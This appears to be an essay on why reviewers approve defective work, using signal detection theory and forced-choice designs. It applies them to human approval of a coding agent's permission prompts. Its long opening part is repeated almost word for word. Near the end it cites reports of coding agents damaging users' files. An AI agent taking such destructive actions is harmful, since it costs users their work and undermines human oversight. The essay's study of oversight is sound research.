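# Choosing among flawed alternatives as a remedy for reviewers who approve too readily

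## Why reviewers approve too much, and how choosing differs from approving

Much of the work that organisations produce has to pass a reviewer before it takes effect. A manager signs off a policy, an engineer approves a colleague's change to a program, and someone working with an AI coding agent allows or refuses its next command. AI models now do some of this reviewing too. Usually the reviewer sees one item and approves or rejects it, which is called yes/no review here. Reviewers often approve defective work this way. One proposed remedy is what psychologists call a forced choice, in which reviewers must pick one of two or more candidates, some of which may have been broken on purpose.

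Suppose a hospital drafts a rule that staff may open a patient's record if they belong to the patient's care team or are on duty. The drafter meant "and", not "or". As written, the rule lets a cook open any patient's record while on shift. A manager asked to approve this rule on its own may well find it sensible and sign. Now suppose the manager sees it next to an otherwise identical version that says "and", and has to pick one. The manager can no longer sign whatever arrives, and the one word that differs is hard to miss.

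In that example, the manager lost the option of simple approval and also gained a comparison that made the fault easier to see. Either change could occur without the other, and neither prevents the second version from being bad too. The second version locks out a surgeon on the patient's care team who phones in from home during an emergency. A manager who picks it has picked the better rule, but the hospital still may not have a rule it should adopt. We should therefore ask separately whether choosing removes a bias, whether it helps a reviewer see defects, and whether it can ever show that no option is good enough.

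Acceptance bias is a reviewer's tendency to approve what is put forward more readily than the evidence warrants. Different habits can produce it. The manager may have noticed something odd about the "or" but signed anyway because signing was quicker than objecting and holding a meeting. That is a lenient criterion, where the criterion is the amount of evidence of a defect that a reviewer needs before rejecting. The manager may instead have expected no fault because the last forty drafts from the same office were fine, or may not have read past the first clause. Or the manager may have read the draft closely, had a doubt, and decided that the drafter must know better. The signature looks the same in every case, but a cure for one habit may do nothing for another.

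### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for telling such causes apart. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes it as a framework for decisions under uncertainty. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, and it mainly separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. The "signal" can be a faint tone, a tumour on an X-ray or a guilty defendant. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection as an application, with unacceptable items as the signals, so for a reviewer the signal is a defect.

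The theory represents how wrong an item looks to the reviewer as a number, *x*. This number varies because some sound rules are clumsily worded and look suspicious, some faulty ones read smoothly, and the reviewer's attention drifts. In the simplest version, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each kind of item, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for sound items and higher for defective ones. The difference between the means, *d′* ("d prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity. When *d′* is 0, defective and sound items look alike, and when it is 2, the average defective item looks two standard deviations worse than the average sound one.

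To get from an impression to a verdict, the reviewer rejects whenever *x* is above some threshold *k*, the criterion. Write Φ(*a*) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the value *a*. Two rates then describe everything the reviewer does:

detection rate (share of defective items rejected) = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

false rejection rate (share of sound items rejected) = Φ(−*k*)

Let *z* be the reverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a position on the curve. Then *z*(detection rate) is *d′* − *k* and *z*(false rejection rate) is −*k*. Subtract the second from the first and the threshold drops out:

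*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with *d′* = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, which gives a detection rate of 93.3% and a false rejection rate of 30.9%. Move the threshold to 2.5 and leave the reviewer's eyesight alone, so to speak, and the formulas give 31% and 0.6%. The reviewer is no worse at telling good from bad and now passes more than two thirds of the defects. (Textbooks would call the second threshold "conservative", because the person is slow to report a signal. When the signal is a defect, being slow to report it means being lenient towards the work.)

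Two people with the same sensitivity can get different shares of answers correct. Wixted imagines two people who study 25 faces and then see those faces mixed with 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. The other says "old" much more freely, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74% correct, yet *d′* is 2 for both. Testing with only one kind of item is not enough either. A person who says "yes" to all 25 old faces may have a superb memory or none at all. Similarly, we can learn very little about a reviewer from a record of approvals if nearly all the work was sound. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to know which items were defective.

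Where ought the threshold to be? Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the answer for an ideal observer, who should say "signal" when the evidence is sufficiently more probable under a signal than without one. In terms of review, "sufficiently" means a ratio β, which is the ratio of sound to defective items multiplied by the ratio of two costs: the cost of rejecting a sound item over the cost of passing a defective one. With the normal curves above, this puts the best threshold at

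*k\** = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*

Suppose *d′* = 2 and a missed defect is as bad as a needless rejection. If the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are defective, is 50%, *k\** is 1 and the ideal reviewer catches 84% of defects. If the base rate is 1%, *k\** rises to about 3.3 and the ideal reviewer catches just under 10%. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore approve about nine in ten defective items. At the same base rate, *k\** returns to 1 if a missed defect is 99 times as bad as a needless rejection.

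Acceptance bias is the amount by which a reviewer's threshold exceeds *k\**, so measuring it requires the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error. A high approval rate or a low detection rate doesn't prove bias by itself. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face conflicting demands, because rare targets justify a high threshold and disastrous misses justify a low one, and that people seem poorly equipped to find the best threshold when one outcome is rare.

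The model can now represent three of the manager's habits. Reluctance to object and the expectation of no faults both raise *k*. Deference probably does too, if it means that contradicting an expert takes stronger evidence than contradicting a novice. There is good reason to think thresholds move like this in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold changes while their sensitivity stays the same. They add that the remedies based on this diagnosis would have failed if declining sensitivity had been the cause. Similarly, the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changes their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

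Skipping items is a different problem, because an unread item gives the reviewer no evidence. Suppose a reviewer with *d′* = 2 and *k* = 1 reads half the items and approves the rest unseen. Both rates halve, to 42% and 8%. The formula then gives a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a threshold of 1.4, neither of which describes how the reviewer treated any item. An estimate of *d′* from review records therefore reflects both how well a reviewer detects faults and how often they read the items.

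### Taking the threshold out

The mathematics of choosing is older than that of approving. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, which built on the nineteenth-century work of Gustav Fechner. Fechner had noticed that people who lift two nearly equal weights sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier, and he attributed this to noise in the sensation. According to Wixted, Thurstone saw that the same idea could be used to measure things that have no physical scale. If two brands each make an impression that varies, and people choose the brand with the stronger impression, then the proportion who choose one over the other shows how far apart the brands are.

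Now give the reviewer one sound and one defective item and ask which is defective. The reviewer picks the item with the larger *x*. The pick is right when the defective item's *x* minus the sound item's *x* comes out above zero. If the two impressions are independent, that difference has a mean of *d′* and a variance of 1 + 1, hence a standard deviation of √2. So

share correct in a two-way forced choice = Φ(*d′*/√2)

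There is no *k* in it. A reviewer who hates to object and a reviewer who objects to everything get the same score if they see equally well. A sensitivity of 1 gives about 76% correct, the figure that also appears in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*. The formulas give these values for *d′* = 2, with half the items defective:

| Threshold *k* | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Correct verdicts, yes/no | Correct picks, forced choice |
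|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 65% | 92% |

The last column gives the theoretical case for choosing as a remedy. The case for using it to measure reviewers is perhaps even better. The formula for *d′* in yes/no review assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which nobody can verify from yes/no answers alone. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) shows that the formula can rank two people in the wrong order. Its example uses two invented people, Tim and John, and gives Tim the better memory. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 old objects and wrongly accepts 500 of 1,000 new ones, while John recognises 800 and wrongly accepts 150. The formula gives Tim a *d′* of 1.3 and John 1.9, and the other usual measures also favour John. Had Tim been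 as cautious as John, he would have recognised 850 old objects and wrongly accepted 100 new ones. In a simulated forced choice, Tim gets 87.8% right and John 78.9%.

Forced choice avoids the error because each choice compares a random old item with a random new one, wherever they fall on the scale. A theorem shows that the share of correct forced choices equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The strength distributions need not be normal, as long as people pick the stronger item.

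Choosing scores 92% in the table, higher than any figure in the yes/no column, but the reviewer's ability to tell sound items from defective ones is the same throughout the model (*d′* = 2). Part of the gain comes from removing a badly placed threshold. The rest, from 84% to 92%, comes from seeing two items and knowing that exactly one is defective. Ordinary review doesn't guarantee that. Whoever runs the review can guarantee it only by planting a defect in a copy of a sound item, which requires already knowing that the original is sound and so doesn't need review.

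A forced choice also doesn't make reviewers read. A reviewer who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest scores 71%. But careless reviewers now guess where they would have approved, and they are wrong half the time. An organiser who knows the right answers can see those errors.

The hospital's pair of rules is a reason not to take the constant *d′* too literally, though. The model assumes that an item leaves the same impression beside another item as it does alone, but seeing an "and" next to an "or" surely changes how the "or" looks. Whether comparison makes defects more visible depends on the material and the display, so we can't determine it from the formulas.

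A forced choice also can't show whether either option is acceptable. The pick depends only on the difference between the reviewer's two impressions, so a pair rated 0 and 2 gives the same answer as a pair rated 3 and 5. If both rules are defective, the reviewer still names one as better, and the answer doesn't show that both should go. The reviewer may even feel confident in the choice. Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski (2017), in *Confidence in forced-choice recognition*, found that people choosing which of two items they had seen before were more confident when the evidence for the chosen item was strong, and also when the evidence for the other item was strong. If confidence tracked the gap between the items, stronger evidence for the other item should have lowered it. People evidently keep some sense of how strong each item is on its own, but a forced choice gives them no way to report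 it.

A none-acceptable option would let the reviewer reject every candidate. It would also bring back the threshold, because the reviewer would again have to decide how bad is too bad. Brady and colleagues make a similar point about police lineups, where the task is fundamentally a yes/no decision because the witness can reject the whole lineup.

### Do people compare?

All of this assumes that a reviewer shown two items compares them. A reviewer might instead save effort by looking only at the left-hand item, taking it if it seems all right and otherwise taking the one on the right. The share correct would then equal the yes/no figure in the table, 65% for the most lenient reviewer, and acceptance bias would remain as a preference for whichever item comes first.

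Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, found signs of this in memory tests with pairs of words. People sometimes chose the left-hand word once they recognised it, without properly comparing the two. The tests also included pairs in which both words were old or both were new. People took much longer over two new words than over two old ones, as one would expect if they stopped at the first word they recognised. When a different task asked which of two items was higher or lower on some attribute, the preference for one side disappeared. Jou and colleagues attributed this to how strongly each question requires a comparison. If the result carries over to review, "which of these rules lets more people in?" is a safer question than "which of these rules is right?"

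An eye-tracking study by Starns, Chen and Staub in 2017 found that some people answered without looking at the second word. Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, doubted that this shortcut is common and tested for it. They took data from 63 people who had answered both yes/no and forced-choice questions about a single list of words, and fitted a model in which some fraction of the forced choices were judgments of the left-hand word alone. For more than half of the people, the best estimate of that fraction was zero. After a penalty for the extra parameter, a model in which people always compare the two words fit better for 87% of them. In simulations where a fifth of the choices were single-word judgments, the test detected them at least 97% of the time.

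Kellen and colleagues suggest that the eye-tracking set-up, with the words at opposite edges of the screen, may have encouraged people to judge the words one at a time. I doubt that a reviewer with two long policies in separate windows would be any more likely to compare them directly.

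## Why reviewers approve too much, and how choosing differs from approving

Much of the work that organisations produce needs a reviewer's approval before it takes effect. A manager signs off a policy, an engineer passes a colleague's change to a program, and someone working with an AI coding agent allows or refuses its next command. AI models now do some of this reviewing too. Usually the reviewer sees one item and approves or rejects it, which is called yes/no review. These reviewers often approve defective work. One proposed remedy is to show them two or more candidates, some perhaps broken on purpose, and require them to pick one. Psychologists call this a forced choice.

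Suppose a hospital drafts a rule that staff may open a patient's record if they belong to the patient's care team or are on duty. The drafter meant "and". With "or", a cook on the lunch shift can open every record in the hospital. A manager asked to approve this rule on its own may well find it sensible and sign. If the manager instead has to choose between this version and an otherwise identical one that says "and", signing whatever arrives is no longer possible, and the differing word is hard to miss.

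Giving the manager a choice removed the option of simple approval and added a comparison that draws attention to the fault. Either change could occur without the other, and neither prevents the second version from being bad too. That version locks out a surgeon on the patient's care team who logs in from home during an emergency, so a manager who picks it has picked the better rule but may still have picked one the hospital should not adopt. This leaves three separate questions: whether choosing removes a bias, whether it helps a reviewer see defects, and whether it can ever show that no option is good enough.

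Acceptance bias is a reviewer's tendency to approve whatever comes up for review more readily than the evidence warrants. Different habits can produce it. The manager may have noticed something odd about the "or" but signed anyway because objecting would have meant a meeting. In that case the manager had a lenient criterion. A reviewer's criterion is the amount of evidence of a defect they need before rejecting. Or the manager may have expected no fault because the last forty drafts from the same office were fine. The manager may also have stopped reading after the first clause, or read closely, had a doubt, and decided that the drafter must know better. The signature doesn't show which habit led to it, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

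### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for distinguishing such causes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes it as a framework for decisions under uncertainty. The theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. The "signal" can be a faint tone, a tumour on an X-ray or a guilty defendant. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection among the applications, with unacceptable items as the signals, so for a reviewer the signal is a defect.

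The theory represents how wrong an item looks to the reviewer as a number, *x*. This number varies because some sound rules are clumsily worded, some faulty ones read smoothly, and the reviewer's attention drifts. In the simplest version, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 for both sound and defective items. The mean is 0 for sound items and a higher value, *d′* ("d prime"), for defective ones. The distance between the two means, *d′*, is the reviewer's sensitivity. When *d′* is 0, defective and sound items look alike, and when it is 2, the average defective item looks two standard deviations worse than the average sound one.

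To get from an impression to a verdict, the reviewer rejects whenever *x* is above some threshold *k*, the criterion. Write Φ(*a*) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the value *a*. Two rates then describe the reviewer's performance:

detection rate (share of defective items rejected) = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

false rejection rate (share of sound items rejected) = Φ(−*k*)

Let *z* be the reverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a position on the curve. Then *z*(detection rate) is *d′* − *k*, and *z*(false rejection rate) is −*k*. Subtract, and the threshold drops out:

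*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with *d′* = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, which gives a detection rate of 93.3% and a false rejection rate of 30.9%. Move the threshold to 2.5 and the formulas give 31% and 0.6%. The reviewer is no worse at telling good from bad and now passes more than two thirds of the defects. (Textbooks would call the second threshold "conservative", because the person is slow to report a signal. When the signal is a defect, being slow to report it means being lenient towards the work.)

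The share of correct answers hides this. Wixted imagines two people who study 25 faces and then see them mixed with 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" much more freely, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74% correct, yet *d′* is 2 for both. Testing with only one kind of item is not enough either, because a person who says "old" to all 25 old faces may have a superb memory or none at all. Likewise, we learn very little about a reviewer from a record of approvals if nearly all the work was sound. Estimating sensitivity requires knowing which items were defective.

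Where ought the threshold to be? Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the answer for an ideal observer, who should say "signal" when the evidence is sufficiently more probable with a signal than without one. In review, "sufficiently" means a ratio β, which is the ratio of sound to defective items multiplied by a ratio of costs: the cost of rejecting a sound item over the cost of passing a defective one. With the normal curves above, this puts the best threshold at

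*k\** = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*

Suppose *d′* = 2 and a missed defect is as bad as a needless rejection. If half the items are defective, *k\** is 1 and the ideal reviewer catches 84% of the defects. If the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are defective, is 1%, *k\** rises to about 3.3 and the detection rate falls to just under 10%. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore approve about nine in ten defective items. If a missed defect is instead 99 times as bad as a needless rejection, *k\** returns to 1 even at the 1% base rate.

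Neither a high approval rate nor a low detection rate proves acceptance bias. In terms of the threshold, the bias is the amount by which *k* exceeds *k\**, and calculating it requires knowing the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face a conflict, because the rarity of targets favors a high threshold while the disastrous consequences of a miss favor a low one. Landy adds that people seem poorly equipped to find the best threshold when one outcome is rare.

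Most of the manager's habits now fit into the model. Reluctance to object and the expectation of no faults both raise *k*. Deference probably does too, if contradicting an expert takes stronger evidence than contradicting a novice. There is good reason to think thresholds move like this in practice. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov this is usually because their threshold changes, not their sensitivity. They add that the remedies based on this diagnosis would have failed if declining sensitivity had been the cause. Similarly, the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changes their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

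Not reading is a different problem, because an unread item supplies no evidence. A reviewer with *d′* = 2 and *k* = 1 who reads half the items and approves the rest unseen would reject 42% of faulty items and 8% of sound ones, half the rates of a reviewer who reads everything. From these rates, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a threshold of 1.4, neither of which describes anything the reviewer did. An estimate of *d′* from review records therefore mixes the ability to see faults with how often the reviewer looks for them.

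### Taking the threshold out

The mathematics of choosing is older than that of approving. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, building on Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work with weights. Fechner noticed that people who lift two nearly equal weights sometimes find the lighter one heavier, and he attributed this to noise in the sensation. According to Wixted, Thurstone saw that the same idea could measure things that have no physical scale. If people's impressions of two brands vary and they choose the brand that makes the stronger impression, the proportion who choose brand B shows how far apart the brands are.

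Now give the reviewer one sound and one defective item and ask which is defective. The reviewer picks the item with the larger *x*, and the pick is right when the defective item's *x* minus the sound item's *x* comes out above zero. If the two impressions are independent, that difference has a mean of *d′* and a variance of 1 + 1, hence a standard deviation of √2. So

share correct in a two-way forced choice = Φ(*d′*/√2)

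There is no *k* in it. A reviewer who hates to object and a reviewer who objects to everything get the same score if they see equally well. A sensitivity of 1 gives about 76% correct, the figure that also appears in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*. For *d′* = 2, with half the items defective, the formulas give these values:

| Threshold *k* | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Correct verdicts, yes/no | Correct picks, forced choice |
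|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 65% | 92% |

The last column gives the theoretical case for choosing as a remedy. The case for choosing as a way of measuring reviewers may be even stronger. The yes/no formula for *d′* assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which nobody can verify from yes/no answers alone. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which Tim has a better memory than John, but the formula ranks John higher. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 old objects and wrongly accepts 500 of 1,000 new ones, while John's figures are 800 and 150. The formula gives Tim a *d′* of 1.3 and John 1.9, and the other usual measures also favour John. Had Tim been as cautious as John, Tim's figures would have been 850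 and 100. In a simulated forced choice, Tim gets 87.8% right and John 78.9%.

Forced choice avoids the error because each choice is between a random old item and a random new one, wherever they fall on the scale. A theorem supports this. If we plot the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves from high to low, the area under the curve equals the share of correct answers in a forced choice. This holds even if the distributions aren't normal, as long as people pick the stronger item.

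In the model, the reviewer's ability to tell defective items from sound ones is the same throughout (*d′* is 2), yet choosing scores 92%, higher than every figure in the table's yes/no column. Part of the gain comes from removing a badly placed threshold. The rest, from 84% to 92%, comes from having two items to look at and knowing that exactly one is defective. Ordinary review doesn't offer that guarantee. Whoever runs the review can come close by planting a defect in a copy of the item, but the original may already have a defect.

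The format also doesn't make reviewers read. A reviewer who looks at half the pairs and guesses on the others scores 71%. But a reviewer who would have approved carelessly now picks at random, and the errors will show if the organiser knows the right answers.

The constant *d′* should not be taken too literally, though. The model assumes that an item makes the same impression beside other items as it does alone, but in the hospital's pair of rules, seeing "and" beside "or" surely changes how the "or" looks. The formulas cannot be used to determine whether comparison makes defects more visible, because that depends on the material and the display.

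Choosing between two options also doesn't show whether either is acceptable. The choice depends only on the difference between the reviewer's impressions of them, so a pair at 0 and 2 gives the same answer as a pair at 3 and 5. Given two defective rules, the reviewer still names one as the better, and the answer doesn't show that both should be rejected. The reviewer may even feel confident in it. *Confidence in forced-choice recognition* (Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski, 2017) found that people choosing which of two items they had seen before were more confident when the evidence for the chosen item was strong, and also when the evidence for the other item was strong. If confidence tracked the gap between the items, stronger evidence for the other item should have lowered it. People evidently keep some sense of how strong each item is on its own, but a forced choice gives them no way to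 report it.

A none-acceptable option would let reviewers reject every candidate. It would also bring back the threshold, since they would again have to decide how bad is too bad. Brady and colleagues make a similar point about police lineups, where the task is fundamentally a yes/no decision because a witness can reject the whole lineup.

### Do people compare?

All of this assumes that a reviewer shown two items compares them. A reviewer might instead judge only the left-hand item, take it if it seems all right, and otherwise take the one on the right. The share correct would then equal the yes/no figure in the table, which is 65% for the most lenient reviewer, and acceptance bias would remain as a preference for whichever item comes first.

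Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, found signs that people choosing between two items in a recognition test sometimes picked the left-hand one once they recognised it, without properly comparing the two. Some pairs were tricks, with both items old or both new. People took much longer over two new items than over two old ones, as one would expect if they were looking for something they recognised and stopping when they found it. The preference for one side disappeared when people instead had to say which of two items was higher or lower on some attribute. Jou and colleagues attributed this to how strongly each question requires a comparison. If the result carries over to review, asking "which of these rules lets more people in?" is safer than asking "which of these rules is right?"

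An eye-tracking study by Starns, Chen and Staub in 2017 found people answering without having looked at the second word. But Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, doubted that this shortcut is common and tested for it. They took data from 63 people who had answered both yes/no and forced-choice questions about a single list of words, and fitted models in which some fraction of the forced choices were judgments of the left-hand word alone. For more than half of the people, the best estimate of that fraction was zero. After a penalty for extra parameters, the plain comparison model fit best for 87% of the people. In simulations where the fraction was a fifth, the test detected the shortcut at least 97% of the time.

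Kellen and colleagues suggest that the eye-tracking set-up, which put the words at opposite edges of the screen, may have encouraged people to judge the words one at a time. Showing a reviewer two long policies in separate windows could have the same effect.

Research on vision, where the alternatives often appear one after the other, is less encouraging. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and ran a new one comparing a forced choice with two successive yes/no judgements with the same timing. They found little evidence that forced choice is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged, and the √2 rule failed in their own experiment. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another reanalysis, also found strong and widespread effects of order.

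*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes the criterion bias in judging single items from the position bias in choosing between them. Position bias is easier to handle. Brady and colleagues recommend putting the right answer on each side equally often, then checking whether the picks split about evenly. Deference may need a similar precaution. A label that marks one version as the expert's own gives the reviewer a reason to pick it unread, so such labels should probably be removed.

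### Tests with both formats

Memory researchers have often given the same people both kinds of question. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, showed students 280 words for five seconds each, then tested them on a mix of single words and pairs. They note that people do reliably better on pairs, by an amount that signal-detection theory predicts. Predictions from each student's yes/no answers accounted for 69% of the variation in forced-choice accuracy. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, argue that two processes contribute to recognition and that the simple signal-detection model distorts the estimates. Accuracy as estimated by their own models also did not differ between the formats.

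Other comparisons do show a higher *d′* for forced choice, including one of younger and older adults in *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*. Such differences need care, because failing to divide by √2 when computing *d′* from pairs inflates it. *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences* allows a rough check. Its younger adults recognised 80% of old items and wrongly accepted 35% of new ones, which implies a *d′* of about 1.2 and predicts 81% correct in a forced choice. They scored 84%, so choosing improved their discrimination only slightly, if at all.

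Judging an argument is closer to finding a fault in a policy than recognising a word is. People are known to accept believable conclusions whether or not they follow from the premises. For example, "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly" sounds fine but is invalid. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two arguments together and judged which was valid, and the effect of belief vanished. In the third, they could view only one set of premises at a time, and the effect returned, with people judging the arguments with unbelievable conclusions more accurately. It seems that people scrutinised plausible conclusions less when they had to take the arguments in turn. For the hospital's manager, putting two rules side by side on one page may therefore be quite a different remedy from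 putting them in separate attachments.

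## Permission prompts in a coding agent: one command, approve or refuse

A coding agent is an AI model that works on a program largely by itself, running commands to read and edit files, install software or delete things. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most widely used. In its original set-up, it shows the user any command that could change something and waits for a yes or no before running it. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. This is a very simple form of yes/no review, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a measurement of how well people do it.

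Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. In all, 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. Each tester gave one answer, so sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 12% and 16%.

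Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The prompts may have worn them down, but the two figures come from different people, because no tester saw more than one dangerous command. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap. People who click without reading get through 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them.

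Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure shows carelessness by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. It is more telling that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

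The 13.6% may not apply to working developers. A developer who approves deleting a database may lose it, while a tester in a practice environment loses nothing and may want to finish. The testers were therefore probably less careful than owners of the code would be, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. It is also unclear how much they resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text, but as developers in the chart caption that the developer Simon Willison transcribed.

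Anthropic also had a product to justify, and poor results from human reviewers strengthened its case. It published the result while announcing that an automatic check would replace most of the prompts, and reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their ability to tell unsafe commands from safe ones is unknown. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that for people who check every action carefully, the automatic check is arguably a step backwards.

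### Why people refuse more plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and submit it for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual commands. This gap could arise simply because a plan contains many steps and a user can object to any of them, though people may also scrutinise plans more closely, as Anthropic infers. If each step had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, the same as a single command, and the steps were independent, users would object to at least one step in 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39% of 16-step plans. Real plans vary in length and their steps are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

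Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, which stops a job that is half done. The agent hasn't changed anything yet, and a rejection is the normal way to ask for a different approach. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Handing over a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. The researchers take this to mean that users often redirect the agent before it touches any code. These developers also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. If Anthropic's users resemble them, reluctance to object is therefore unlikely to explain the 97% approval rate.

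Plans may also be easier to judge, because a plan usually describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts of this kind. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

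However, the 39% doesn't measure how many faulty plans people catch. A user can reject a sound plan over taste and then approve one with a serious fault. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study in which people could correct an agent's plan before it ran, some participants missed errors. The researchers add that participants may easily have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing.

### Lenient, or not reading?

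The testers may have seen something wrong with the command and let it pass, or they may not have looked. The formulas in the previous section show how much this matters for a forced choice. They need a false rejection rate, which the experiment lacks, so let us borrow the 3% of prompts that users refuse in production and treat all of those refusals as mistaken. Then

*d′* = *z*(0.136) − *z*(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

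share correct in a two-way choice = Φ(0.78/√2) = 71%

On this account the testers had modest sensitivity and a very lenient criterion of 1.88. Now suppose instead that 13.6% of them read the prompt and recognised the danger, while everyone else approved without looking. Given a safe and a dangerous command and told to pick the safe one, the readers would all be right and the others would guess:

share correct in a two-way choice = 0.136 + 0.864/2 = 57%

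For comparison, a yes/no reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones is right 55% of the time when half the commands are dangerous. A forced choice would improve accuracy a lot for the lenient testers but hardly at all for those who don't read the commands.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the 3% refusal rate comes from other people answering other prompts, and some of those refusals were surely justified. The result is also sensitive to that rate. With the 7% implied by Anthropic's earlier post, *d′* falls to 0.38 and the forced-choice prediction to about 60%, barely different from the prediction for people who don't read.

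The testers' answers to safe prompts could help separate the two explanations. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in the session, when they caught 17% of dangerous ones. If the catch rate fell to 5% entirely because of a more lenient criterion, refusals of safe commands should have fallen to about 0.5%. If it fell because fewer testers were reading the commands, both rates should have shrunk in proportion, leaving refusals of safe commands at about 0.9%. Telling 0.5% from 0.9% would take thousands of safe prompts, but an experiment with 1,053 sessions may well have produced enough.

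Other evidence suggests that people check too little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants resolved 28 of 71 such faults. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the extra time must have gone on the repair. When they missed a fault, they usually rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had noticed a problem and let it go would presumably have been less confident.

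In that experiment, participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one in which the tests had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The numbers are small, but an obvious failure seems to make people check more closely, though only for a short time.

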